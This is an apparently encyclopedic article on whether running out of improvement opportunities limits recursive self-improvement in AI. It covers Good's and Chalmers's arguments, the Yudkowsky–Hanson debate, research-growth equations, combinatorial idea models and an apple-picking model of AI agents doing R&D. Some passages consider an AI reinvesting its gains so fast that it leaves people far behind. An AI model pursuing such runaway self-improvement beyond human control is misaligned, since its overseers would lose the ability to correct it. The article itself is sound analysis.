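# Whether the supply of improvement opportunities limits recursive self-improvement in AI

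## What it would mean for AI improvements to run out

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which can then be used in the same way. Laboratories already use AI systems to write code, propose changes to training methods and run experiments. If this work makes the next system better, that system can do the same for its own successor. Each round uses up some improvement opportunities. An improvement opportunity is a change to an AI system, or to how people build it, that would make the system better but that nobody has made yet. Examples include a faster routine for multiplying matrices on a chip and a better rule for adjusting a model during training. How far AI can improve this way depends partly on whether there are always more opportunities to find.

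Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to a note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, a system has to improve its own ability to make improvements, since merely improving itself would give only a steady succession of gains. The broad sense is the safest because it leaves open whether progress speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger claim, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute (computing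 power).

### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he argued that the machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

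The premise is weaker than the conclusion. Even if a machine better than people at design can produce a successor better than itself, we still don't know how much better the successor would be or how long it would take to build. The improvement that produced the successor has also already been made, so the successor may not find the next one as easily as its designer found the last, even though it is a better designer.

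The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because skill at design does not keep rising with intelligence. It could also fail because gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but if the halving continues forever, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

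Chalmers thought larger gains were more likely than smaller ones. He cited Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage over the average person in design ability, he argued, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. This is a good reply, but it leaves the proportionality thesis unsupported rather than refuted, and what happens to the gains still depends on what remains to be discovered.

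### Four things "running out" can mean

In the simplest case, no improvements remain. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip, and even a cleverer researcher, human or artificial, cannot make it exceed the chip's full capacity. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that now runs at 50% efficiency can improve only by a factor of two.

In other cases, improvements remain but finding them takes too much compute. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20 (Cunningham and Shetty 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). That is about 35 trials for each success, which takes little compute when a trial runs for five minutes on one chip. The same number of trials would take far too much compute for many ideas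 about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Some of those ideas can be confirmed only at full scale, where one trial can tie up thousands of chips for weeks, so an agent might well think of the right change and never learn that it works.

An AI system's reach, written λ, is the range of improvements it can find however long it searches, so more trials do not help if an improvement lies outside that range. A public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) as fast as possible suggests how improvements within and beyond reach may differ. Human contestants developed Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights, which cut training time by 21%. Two later patches, which contestants made with the help of AI systems, replaced slow code with faster library calls and merged two operations on the chip. Each gained about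 1%. Cunningham and Shetty describe such patches as shallow compared with Muon. The comparison is only suggestive, because Muon dates from October 2024 and the systems behind the recent patches never had the chance to find it first.

Finally, plenty of improvements may remain within reach and at a fair price, and be worth too little. Suppose that training has two necessary steps: the model writes practice answers, and then a second program adjusts the model in the light of them. Each step takes half the compute, and AI agents can speed up only the writing. Cunningham and colleagues give the formula for costs that add up in this way:

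1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole, A₁ that of the neglected step and A₂ that of the step which AI improves. Doubling A₂ raises the efficiency of the whole by 33%. Doubling it again adds 20%, then 11%, then 6%, and the total gain can never exceed a factor of two. The agents are still finding improvements as large as before, but the step they improve makes up a shrinking share of the total work. Thorstad makes the same point with a less even split, in which speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm by any amount makes the whole run at most ten times faster.

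### The standard research equation

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it goes on. To apply it to AI they need a measure of progress, and the usual choice is algorithmic efficiency, A: how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. If A doubles, half the compute suffices. Cunningham and colleagues offer the training of a model to GPT-2's level as an illustration. Algorithmic progress cut the time this takes by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means that A rose 700-fold, or a little over nine doublings in seven years. (That is the record for one small and old model. A fuller measure would also take in what models can do once people put them to use.)

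Diminishing returns set in when each further gain takes more research effort than the last, because researchers made the easier improvements first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty FDA-approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researcher, so handing the work to AI does not remove it. That is true, but AI could still find improvements at a faster rate if it speeds up research by more than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

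Speeds of this kind are best expressed as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. When one quantity is a power of another, the elasticity is the exponent.

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of growth implied that a larger research effort should bring permanently faster growth, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. Applied to AI, Jones's revised model reads:

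growth of A = R^a × A^(1−b)

"Growth of A" means the amount added to A per unit of time, and R is research effort. The exponent a measures how the rate of discovery changes with effort. If a = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate, while a lower value means that researchers partly get in each other's way. As A rises, past discoveries provide tools for later ones but also use up the easy finds. The exponent b measures the net effect, and a higher b means that research gets harder faster.

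Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises per unit of time:

growth rate of A = R^a / A^b

If R is a fixed number of people, the numerator, R^a, stays constant while the denominator, A^b, rises, so progress slows whenever b is above zero. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, R^a has to rise as fast as A^b. This means a times the growth rate of R must equal b times the growth rate of A, so efficiency grows a/b times as fast as effort. The ratio a/b is the return to research, r, which is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when cumulative research effort rises by 1%.

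Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper to produce and run, so the same hardware supplies more research. The simplest assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and leaving out the constant of proportionality, gives:

growth rate of A = A^a / A^b = A^(a−b)

The growth rate now rises with A only if a is greater than b, that is, if r exceeds 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the research effort, and progress accelerates if the doubled effort eventually more than doubles efficiency again.

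The table works this through for a = 1, with a first doubling of A that takes twelve months.

| b | r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |

At b = 0.5 the growth rate is the square root of A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. These shrinking intervals add up to only 41 months, at which point A is infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical extreme, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. No real process reaches infinity, so some limit outside the equation has to take effect first. At b = 2 each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Progress never ends, since A rises by the same amount every year, but the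 tenth doubling alone would take 512 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, concluded in a passage quoted on LessWrong that self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", because a middle course would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In the equation, steady exponential growth does require r to be exactly 1. But growth changes more gradually when r is near 1 than his remark suggests. At b = 0.95, r is just above 1 and progress accelerates, but A must rise about a thousandfold before its doubling time falls to 0.71 times its initial value. At b = 0.5, the same speed-up takes a single doubling.

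The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort growing as fast as A. If a 1% rise in A brought only a 0.5% rise in effort, perhaps because experiments need chips that better algorithms cannot supply, r would have to exceed 2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two further elasticities, of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency and of research effort with respect to capabilities, and check whether the product exceeds 1. They estimate r at about 1, from a calibration they call very rough.

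### What a single number leaves out

Jones's equation describes all past discoveries by one number, A. Suppose two laboratories have the same A, but one reached it through a few deep ideas and never tidied up its code, while the other has excellent code and no deep ideas. The equation predicts the same future progress for both, given the same research effort. But an AI agent that is good at tidying code would make quick progress at the first laboratory and very little at the second. Cunningham and Shetty raise this objection against most existing models of AI research, and propose a model that separately tracks the improvements an agent can make and those it can't.

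The equation captures only one of the four meanings of running out, which is that each improvement takes more effort than the last. It has no ceiling, because A keeps rising forever, however large b is. It also has no improvements that a system cannot find, since enough effort always produces the next gain. It could represent improvements losing their value only through a change in the exponents, which the standard version holds constant. Cunningham and colleagues allow the elasticities to change as A rises, so AI progress may meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it. They call such an episode a growth spurt.

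What happens after the first gains therefore depends on which improvements remain as well as on how many researchers are looking for them. There are four main possibilities. Improvements already made may open up new ones at least as fast as AI systems use up the old. Each system may instead find all the improvements it can and then plateau until a more capable system arrives. A third possibility, the closest to Jones's equation, is that improvements get harder to find while the systems looking for them get better, and r determines which happens faster. Finally, software may stop improving because it has come as close as it can to the best performance possible on the hardware.

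## The view that each improvement opens the way to others

Improvement opportunities might never run out, because each improvement could create more of them (renewal). If renewal is fast enough, taking the easiest improvements first does little to slow later progress, because discoveries make previously hard problems easy.

### How one discovery makes others easier

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for this view in blog posts during a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008), he describes a cascade, in which one development leads to another of a different kind. His main historical example is farming. Farming kept people in one place, where they traded repeatedly. Repeated trade led them to record debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses, which supported cities where some people could spend their lives on a single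 subject.

Yudkowsky guesses that a similar cascade separated human brains from those of chimpanzees. In his account, evolution kept searching at the same rate but came upon a run of improvements, each close to the last. In the standard research equation, this would make the exponent b negative for a while, because past discoveries would help later ones more than they used up the easy finds. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers.

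Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His examples are calculus and the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. When the ribosome first evolved, it could make far more kinds of protein than the cell needed.

Automatic differentiation is an example from machine learning. To train a neural network, researchers need its gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect its error. They used to derive the gradient by hand for each new family of models and then write code to compute it, which was slow and led to mistakes. Theano, a software library, and its successors automated this step. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, credits this automation with opening neural networks to a much wider group of researchers and, together with large datasets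 and graphics chips, with setting off the rise of deep learning. The software saved labour on existing models and also let people try designs whose gradients hardly anyone would have bothered to work out by hand.

It is hard to say how many later discoveries automatic differentiation made possible, because the datasets and chips arrived in the same years. Nobody can automate the same task twice, so new opportunities will keep appearing only if other tools matter as much. Drexler thinks many such tools are arriving at once, including programs that choose training settings, write code for chips and keep track of experiments. He adds that relieving a single bottleneck brings only a modest gain.

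The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar argument about science as a whole in *Secular Stagnation? Not in Your Life* (2014). In response to economists who think the easy inventions are gone, he argues that science also produces research tools, and that better tools put harder discoveries within reach. Astronomers could not have discovered the moons of Jupiter without telescopes, however hard they tried. X-ray crystallography, which physicists developed to study crystals, later gave biologists crucial evidence for the structure of DNA. Such tools make new discoveries possible, as well as reducing the effort that discovery takes.

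Better tools do not always outweigh diminishing returns, however. Thorstad uses the fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research as evidence of diminishing returns, and that fall took place in the same decades in which biologists learned to read and edit genes.

Some improvements also do nothing for later research. A comment on *Recursion, Magic*, another post from the 2008 debate, distinguishes ordinary productivity gains from "reinvestable improvement", which goes into better tools for making even better tools. Computers sped up office work, which does not produce better computers. The commenter doubts that computer science would be far behind its current state without the mouse. Similarly, making an AI system write clearer emails improves it but does little to help anyone build its successor.

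### When a chain of improvements sustains itself

Yudkowsky describes how renewal could keep going using a number from nuclear physics called the multiplication factor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The factor is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies out if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

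For AI, the corresponding number would be how many further improvements each improvement leads to, on average. If it is 0.5, an initial improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, then an eighth, and these add up to one further improvement. If it is 0.9, the total is nine further improvements, and if it is 0.99, the total is 99. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. Progress can therefore stop even if improvements lead to others, and when the number is just below 1, a small rise can greatly increase the total.

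The speed of self-improvement also depends on the delay between finding an improvement and having a better system that can look for the next one. A similar delay slowed the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, which had a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that it grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrive late. If the neutrons released immediately had sustained the same factor on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the delay varies with the type of improvement. A faster kernel can go into use the same day, but a better pre-training method helps only after someone has trained a new model with it.

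Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration and warns against treating it as an argument by analogy. Uranium atoms are all alike, but each improvement to a program is different. Repeating the method Newton used to discover calculus would not produce a second calculus twice as powerful. An average multiplication factor for AI would have to cover very different kinds of improvement, and nobody has measured such a factor.

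His 2013 paper is instead about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system does intellectual work, some of that work goes into better algorithms or more computing power, and the improved system then does more intellectual work. The return is the size of that increase. Yudkowsky sets out three cases, and in the least favourable one the return grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, 6.908 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds leave the figure there, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

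In the middle case, AI joins the world economy as one contributor among many, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In the third case, an AI reinvests its gains so quickly and profitably that it leaves people far behind.

Yudkowsky favours the third, and his main evidence comes from evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also points out that people built up all their knowledge with much the same brains. They have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to enlarge their brains or change how their neurons work, whereas an AI could improve the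 equivalent of its brain.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. It covers only the range from apes to humans, and further improvement could be harder. Selection for intelligence may also have grown stronger over that range, because human ancestors came to compete mainly with one another and a clever individual needed to outwit other clever individuals. Stronger selection could have hidden a rise in difficulty. The second argument, that an AI can reinvest in its own design, identifies a real difference from human history. This difference means the return could be larger than in the past, but it gives no reason to think that each improvement will keep leading to others.

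Yudkowsky acknowledged that some chains of improvements end early. EURISKO, a program written by computer scientist Douglas Lenat around 1980, could modify some of its own rules of thumb. The new rules worked noticeably better and helped it find a few more, but then progress stopped. Yudkowsky argues that EURISKO was far too weak to keep improving itself, so a more capable system might get further. This is plausible, but it means that the multiplication factor depends on the system as well as on the supply of improvements.

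### A simulation of an AI searching for better algorithms

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav (2020), turns part of this argument into a computer model. It represents all possible algorithms as points in a space, each with a number for how good it is at searching for better algorithms. The AI starts at a random point. Each turn, it moves to the best neighbouring point if that is an improvement, then searches a wider block around its position and moves to the best point there. The number of points in the block rises with the square of the AI's intelligence. The AI's resources also grow by 0.1% a turn.

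niplav ran the model in 14 spaces, once in each, for 2,048 turns. The spaces had between one and eight dimensions, and the largest contained 43 million points. In nine of the 14 runs, the AI's intelligence made at least one sudden jump after the first turn. Four runs had one jump, four had two and one had three. One jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. niplav thinks that some very early jumps probably came from simply climbing to the nearest peak. A later jump can happen when an AI is stuck at a local peak and its growing resources let it search far enough to see a higher one.

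This result depends heavily on the landscape. niplav filled the spaces with a method that programmers use to draw artificial mountain ranges, so nearby points have similar values and most points are fairly good. niplav says real algorithms are probably nothing like this, since most possible programs do nothing useful and a few are vastly better than the rest. In such a space, the AI would have to cross large worthless regions. niplav also did only one run per space, so it is impossible to tell how often a given landscape produces jumps. niplav gives the whole piece a confidence rating of "highly unlikely".

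A more basic limitation is that every algorithm in the model exists from the start, and finding one never adds another. In one three-dimensional run, the value of the AI's algorithm went from about 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in the first few turns and then stopped rising, leaving only the slow growth in resources. Better searchers find better algorithms in this model by seeing further across a fixed landscape. The simulation supports the idea that one improvement can suddenly bring a much larger one within reach, but not that this can continue forever.

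### Hanson's reply: many small improvements in many places

Hanson mainly objected to the idea that a single AI system could race ahead of everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes his description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team finds one big innovation in the design of its AI. That innovation helps the team and the AI quickly find several related ones, and together these make the AI more effective than the rest of the world at certain key tasks. Hanson thinks progress comes from many small improvements that many people make in many places. If so, no single improvement would lead to enough others to leave everyone else behind.

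He had given a reason ten years before the debate, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity*. He argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Programmers instead need years of reading and experience, which suggests that they depend on "lots of little insights". The argument is incomplete, because a person can read about calculus on one page and still need years to learn to use it. Expertise therefore takes time even where a few ideas matter most.

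The two men also disagreed about what caused the great accelerations of the past. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) attributed them to changes in the process of discovery itself, such as sexual reproduction in evolution and writing and science in human history. Hanson answered that writing did little for early farmers, since few of them could write. He thought farming began when people had gathered enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He added that being able to rewrite one's own design does not mean knowing how to rewrite it usefully.

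Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) bases the objection on how rarely growth has sped up. Over the last few million years, dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, but growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He concludes that one more new factor, such as an AI's ability to redesign itself, is unlikely to cause a fourth speedup. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls them a weak guide. The comparison also assumes that self-redesign is an ordinary factor, which Yudkowsky denies.

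The history of AI since then partly supports each side. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways rather than a few big ones, which fits Hanson's view. But both models use the transformer, a fairly simple design from 2017, and many of the little improvements would have had no use without it.

Hanson's objection concerns the size of improvements and who makes them, so it largely doesn't challenge the view that each improvement opens the way to others. In his own account of farming, small discoveries accumulate until they make something new possible. Drexler likewise describes an AI industry in which thousands of tools make research easier and some of that research produces better tools, without any single self-improving machine. Improvements could therefore keep opening the way to others even if the gains were spread over many laboratories.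 Whether this can last depends on how fast new possibilities appear and how hard it is to find the good ones, and economists have modeled both.

### Why combinations multiply faster than ideas

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), starts from the observation that new ideas often combine old ones. He compares research to a plant-breeding station, which crosses existing varieties and adds the best of the new ones to its stock for further crosses.

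The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. N ideas form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas give 45. An eleventh idea adds ten more pairs, one with each existing idea, and a thousandth would add 999. Each success therefore opens up more possibilities than the one before, whereas in Thorstad's analogy of a pond that nobody restocks, each success leaves fewer.

Suppose a laboratory starts with ten ideas, and one in ten pairs of ideas yields a useful new one. The table compares the results if the laboratory can test every new pair and if it can test at most 100 pairs a round, rounded to whole ideas.

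| Round | Ideas, if it tests every new pair | Ideas, if it tests at most 100 pairs a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 32 | 31 |
| 4 | 61 | 41 |
| 5 | 194 | 51 |
| 6 | 1,883 | 61 |

The limit makes no difference for the first two rounds. After that, the number of ideas at the first laboratory grows explosively, while the second adds ten per round, however many pairs remain untested. By the sixth round, the second laboratory has more than 1,300 untested pairs, so it is not short of opportunities in the ordinary sense and can grow faster only by testing faster.

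Weitzman drew the same conclusion about whole economies. In his model, the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones limits growth more than the supply of possible ideas does. The long-run growth rate depends on how much of its output a society spends on that work. For AI, the question then becomes how quickly laboratories can test opportunities rather than whether they exist. For many ideas, that speed depends on compute.

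The assumption that one pair in ten succeeds is generous, and it holds the success rate fixed. Researchers probably try the most promising pairs first. A new idea also has to beat the best existing method to be useful, and fewer combinations will do so as that method improves.

### The best of many attempts

Samuel Kortum, another economist, modeled this rising standard in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). He treated research as a series of random draws. Each draw produces a technique, which counts as an improvement only if it is better than every earlier one. Suppose all draws come from the same distribution of quality. After K draws, the chance that the next is the best so far is 1 in K+1, whatever that distribution is. The chance is about 1% after 100 draws and 0.01% after 10,000. Kortum used the model to explain why the number of researchers had grown for decades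 while the number of patents stayed roughly flat.

How much each improvement is worth depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common very good techniques are. Take an exponential tail, in which the chance that a draw has a quality above x is e^(−x). Each extra unit of quality then makes a technique about 2.7 times rarer. Among K draws, the expected number above x is:

K × e^(−x)

This equals 1 when x is the natural logarithm of K, so the best of K draws has a quality of roughly log K. That is about 6.9 for a thousand draws and about 13.8 for a million. Making a thousand times as many draws only doubles the quality of the best one, much as in Yudkowsky's least favourable case.

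If the tail is heavier, so that the chance of a quality above x falls as x^(−α), the best of K draws rises as K^(1/α). With α = 2, a hundred times as many draws always makes the best technique ten times better. If quality means efficiency and research effort goes into draws, the return to research r is 1/α. Kortum found that steady growth from a steadily growing research effort required a tail of this kind.

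In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones removes the need for that assumption by bringing combinations back in. He treats a technique as a recipe that can use any selection from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either in or out, so there are 2^N recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number. The natural logarithm of 2^N is 0.69 × N, so even with an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients.

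The next table gives approximate values for the best pair and the best recipe when both come from the same exponential tail.

| Ingredients | Pairs | Best pair | Recipes | Best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3.8 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 5.2 | 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 780 | 6.7 | 1 trillion | 27.7 |

Combining ingredients only in pairs is not enough. Each doubling of the number of available ingredients roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but adds only about 1.4 to the quality of the best pair. If recipes can combine any number of ingredients, each doubling also doubles the quality of the best recipe.

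The column of recipes also shows how much there is to evaluate. To get the full benefit of 40 ingredients, someone has to know which of a trillion recipes is best. Jones counts an ingredient only once researchers have evaluated the recipes that contain it, so the gain depends on their being able to do this. For the same supply of recipes, r depends on how much effort evaluation takes. If evaluation takes no effort and the number of ingredients rises in proportion to cumulative research effort, r is 1, the threshold that it must pass for progress to accelerate. If each test instead takes the same amount of effort, then after a million tests, 1% more testing improves the best recipe by only about 0.07%, so r is about 0.07 and still falling.

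Real recipes are also less independent than those in the model. Two training methods that share 19 of 20 features will usually perform alike, so a laboratory learns less from testing both than it would from two independent draws. But the similarity also helps, because a researcher who has tested one method can make a good guess about the other.

### AI as a way to choose what to test

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a model around such guesses in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2019). They suppose a researcher can draw on only part of existing knowledge, A. The accessible part is A^φ, which gives 2^(A^φ) possible combinations. AI can help by raising φ, for instance by finding relevant work a person would have missed. It can also help by predicting which combinations are worth trying. A second exponent, θ, measures how strongly the number of discoveries responds to the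 number of possible combinations.

The number of combinations grows exponentially. When θ is zero, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of that number, which cancels the exponential growth and reduces the model to a version of Jones's standard equation. When θ is even slightly above zero, discoveries rise as a power of the number of combinations, and growth eventually becomes explosive. This is the strongest formal case for the view that each improvement opens the way to others, because a prediction tool is an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, one that makes a whole range of later discoveries easier.

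This case is demanding, however. If an AI can look at a million recipes made from 20 ingredients and correctly discard all but one in a thousand, the laboratory has only about a thousand to test. But ten more ingredients multiply the number of recipes by 1,024, which leaves the laboratory with about a million to test again. To keep the number of tests constant, the AI's predictions must become twice as selective with each new ingredient, without discarding the best recipe. A single improvement in prediction, however large, therefore gives only a temporary advantage, and a positive θ amounts to assuming that predictions keep pace with the growing number of recipes.

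In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model a search in which AI ranks the candidates and researchers test them in order. Better rankings make success more likely and shorten the search, but much of the gain may be lost if a laboratory lacks the capacity to run the tests. In AI research, a ranking would have to predict the results of training runs well enough to make most of the runs unnecessary.

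Laboratories do not need to search every combination. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, contestants found improvements that built on earlier ones without trying every possible program. Human researchers have always ignored nearly all combinations and still made progress. This shows that good guesses can find many improvements, but not that the guesses get better as fast as the number of combinations grows.

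The models prove that possible improvements need not run out, because even a modest stock of ideas allows more combinations than anyone could test, but whether useful improvements stay easy to find depends on each model's assumptions. Weitzman assumes a rate of success, Kortum a supply of excellent techniques, and Jones an ability to evaluate vast numbers of recipes, while Agrawal and colleagues assume a value for θ. Only evidence from AI research can show whether these assumptions hold there. Improvements can keep opening the way to others if AI systems get better at choosing what to test about as fast as the choices multiply, but a system whose judgement stays fixed as they multiply can stop making progress with nearly all the possible combinations untried.

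## The view that each AI generation exhausts what it can reach

An AI agent whose ability to find improvements stays fixed will eventually run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty model this idea as a person and a robot picking apples. The person can reach the whole tree, while the robot is cheap and quicker but can reach only the lower branches. Once the robot has cleared those branches, including some apples the person had overlooked, it is of little use until someone builds a taller robot.

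The apples stand for improvement opportunities, and an apple is low-hanging if the agent can find it. A change that would be hard for most engineers still counts as low-hanging if an agent can make it.

### How the model works

Take the whole stock of improvement opportunities at the start as 1. The agents' reach, λ, is the share of this stock that they can find. Spending on human researchers is x_H and spending on agents is x_A. The search speeds s_H and s_A measure how quickly each unit of spending finds improvements that remain. The share still unfound is:

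share remaining = λ × e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both humans and agents can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find. The exponentials come from assuming that a given amount of searching always finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements, however many there are. For example, with s_H = 1, spending 0.1 on humans finds a little under a tenth of them.

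Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the improvements and search ten times as fast as humans for the same money, so that λ = 0.6, s_H = 1 and s_A = 10. At the start, agents find improvements at a rate of λ × s_A = 6 per unit of spending, and humans at a rate of 1, so the money should go to agents. Their rate then falls quickly as the lower branches empty. It matches the human rate when:

x_A = (1/s_A) × ln[λ(s_A − s_H) / ((1−λ)s_H)]

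Here that is 0.1 × ln(13.5), or about 0.26. About 44% of the improvements then remain. These are the 40% that the agents can't reach and another 4% that the agents could still find, but that humans can now find just as cheaply during their own search. All further spending should go to humans.

The formula does not contain x_H, because human work removes improvements from the low and high branches in the same proportion. The switch therefore comes after the same amount of spending on agents, however much human work came before. The formula applies only if λ × s_A is greater than s_H. If these fast agents could reach only 5% of the improvements, their initial rate would be 0.5, and it would be better to spend on humans from the start.

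The table shows the percentage of improvements that remain under different ways of spending the same total.

| Total spending | Agents only | Humans only | Agents up to 0.26, then humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 90 | 62 |
| 0.26 | 44 | 77 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 61 | 35 |
| 0.92 | 40 | 40 | 23 |
| 1.84 | 40 | 16 | 9 |

Agents find far more improvements than humans at first, then plateau with 40% still unfound. Humans catch up when each side has used a budget of about 0.92, so at that budget one agent is worth one human. Doubling the budget helps agents find almost nothing more, while humans leave only 16% unfound, so two agents are worth much less than two humans.

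Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring an agent by the point where it and a human improve an algorithm equally. On their loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms by as much as a skilled professional could in about a week. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same article they say about a month. It also depends on who worked on the algorithm before. If other agents have already made the easy improvements, a new agent of the same kind will look much weaker than it would on an algorithm that only humans had optimised.

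Earlier human work, by contrast, lets agents reach a better final result than they could on their own. If humans have already found half of all the improvements, the same agents reduce the share still unfound from 50% to 20%. An agent can therefore beat the best human result even if it could not have reproduced the work behind that result.

### A jump with each new model

In most models of AI research, better AI makes progress permanently faster, either by making human researchers more productive or by replacing them. In the apple-picking model, agents produce a single jump in progress. In the example, spending 0.26 on agents does work that would have cost 0.81 with humans, a saving of 0.55. Humans then continue from a better position, but each unit of spending on them still removes the same fraction of what is left, so the total saving stays at 0.55 however long they continue.

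Cunningham and Shetty connect this to Jones's research equation by defining algorithmic efficiency as:

A = [ln(1 / share remaining)]^(1/b)

As the share remaining approaches zero, A rises without limit, so humans never hit a ceiling even though the stock of apples is fixed. When b = 1 and only humans search, A rises in proportion to spending, as in Jones's equation with a return to research of 1. At the same b, if only agents search, A never exceeds 0.92 and their return to research falls towards zero. The return to research on the same algorithm can therefore depend on who is searching.

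The next jump comes with a more capable model. Suppose λ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after the old agents have found everything they can. The new agents find the improvements between 0.6 and 0.8, cut the remainder from 40% to 20%, and plateau again. Cunningham and Shetty compare the result to punctuated equilibrium, the pattern in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

The size of each jump depends on how many improvements newly come within reach, and this number may differ between parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty guess that pre-training has few easy improvements, because testing an idea at scale is slow and expensive. They expect more in elicitation, the work of getting better results from a finished model through prompts and supporting software, where an agent can cheaply try many variations. They offer these guesses only as rough heuristics.

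They do not expect overall AI progress to look like a staircase, because new models appear often, developers keep updating the software around them, and AI also helps humans with their own research. Many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve. This is reasonable, but it means a smooth curve is not evidence against the model. A better test is to follow one agent on one problem as spending rises and see whether its gains stop while humans can still find improvements.

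### Tao's jumping machines

The mathematician Terence Tao described a plateau of this kind in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the Erdős problems, some 1,100 mathematical questions posed by Paul Erdős. Over a few months, AI tools had helped solve about 50 of them, and roughly 600 were still open. For about a month, AI systems had solved some problems on their own, but then these solutions stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to set leading models to work on every problem at once. The models made minor observations and found that some problems already had published solutions, but they produced no new solutions.

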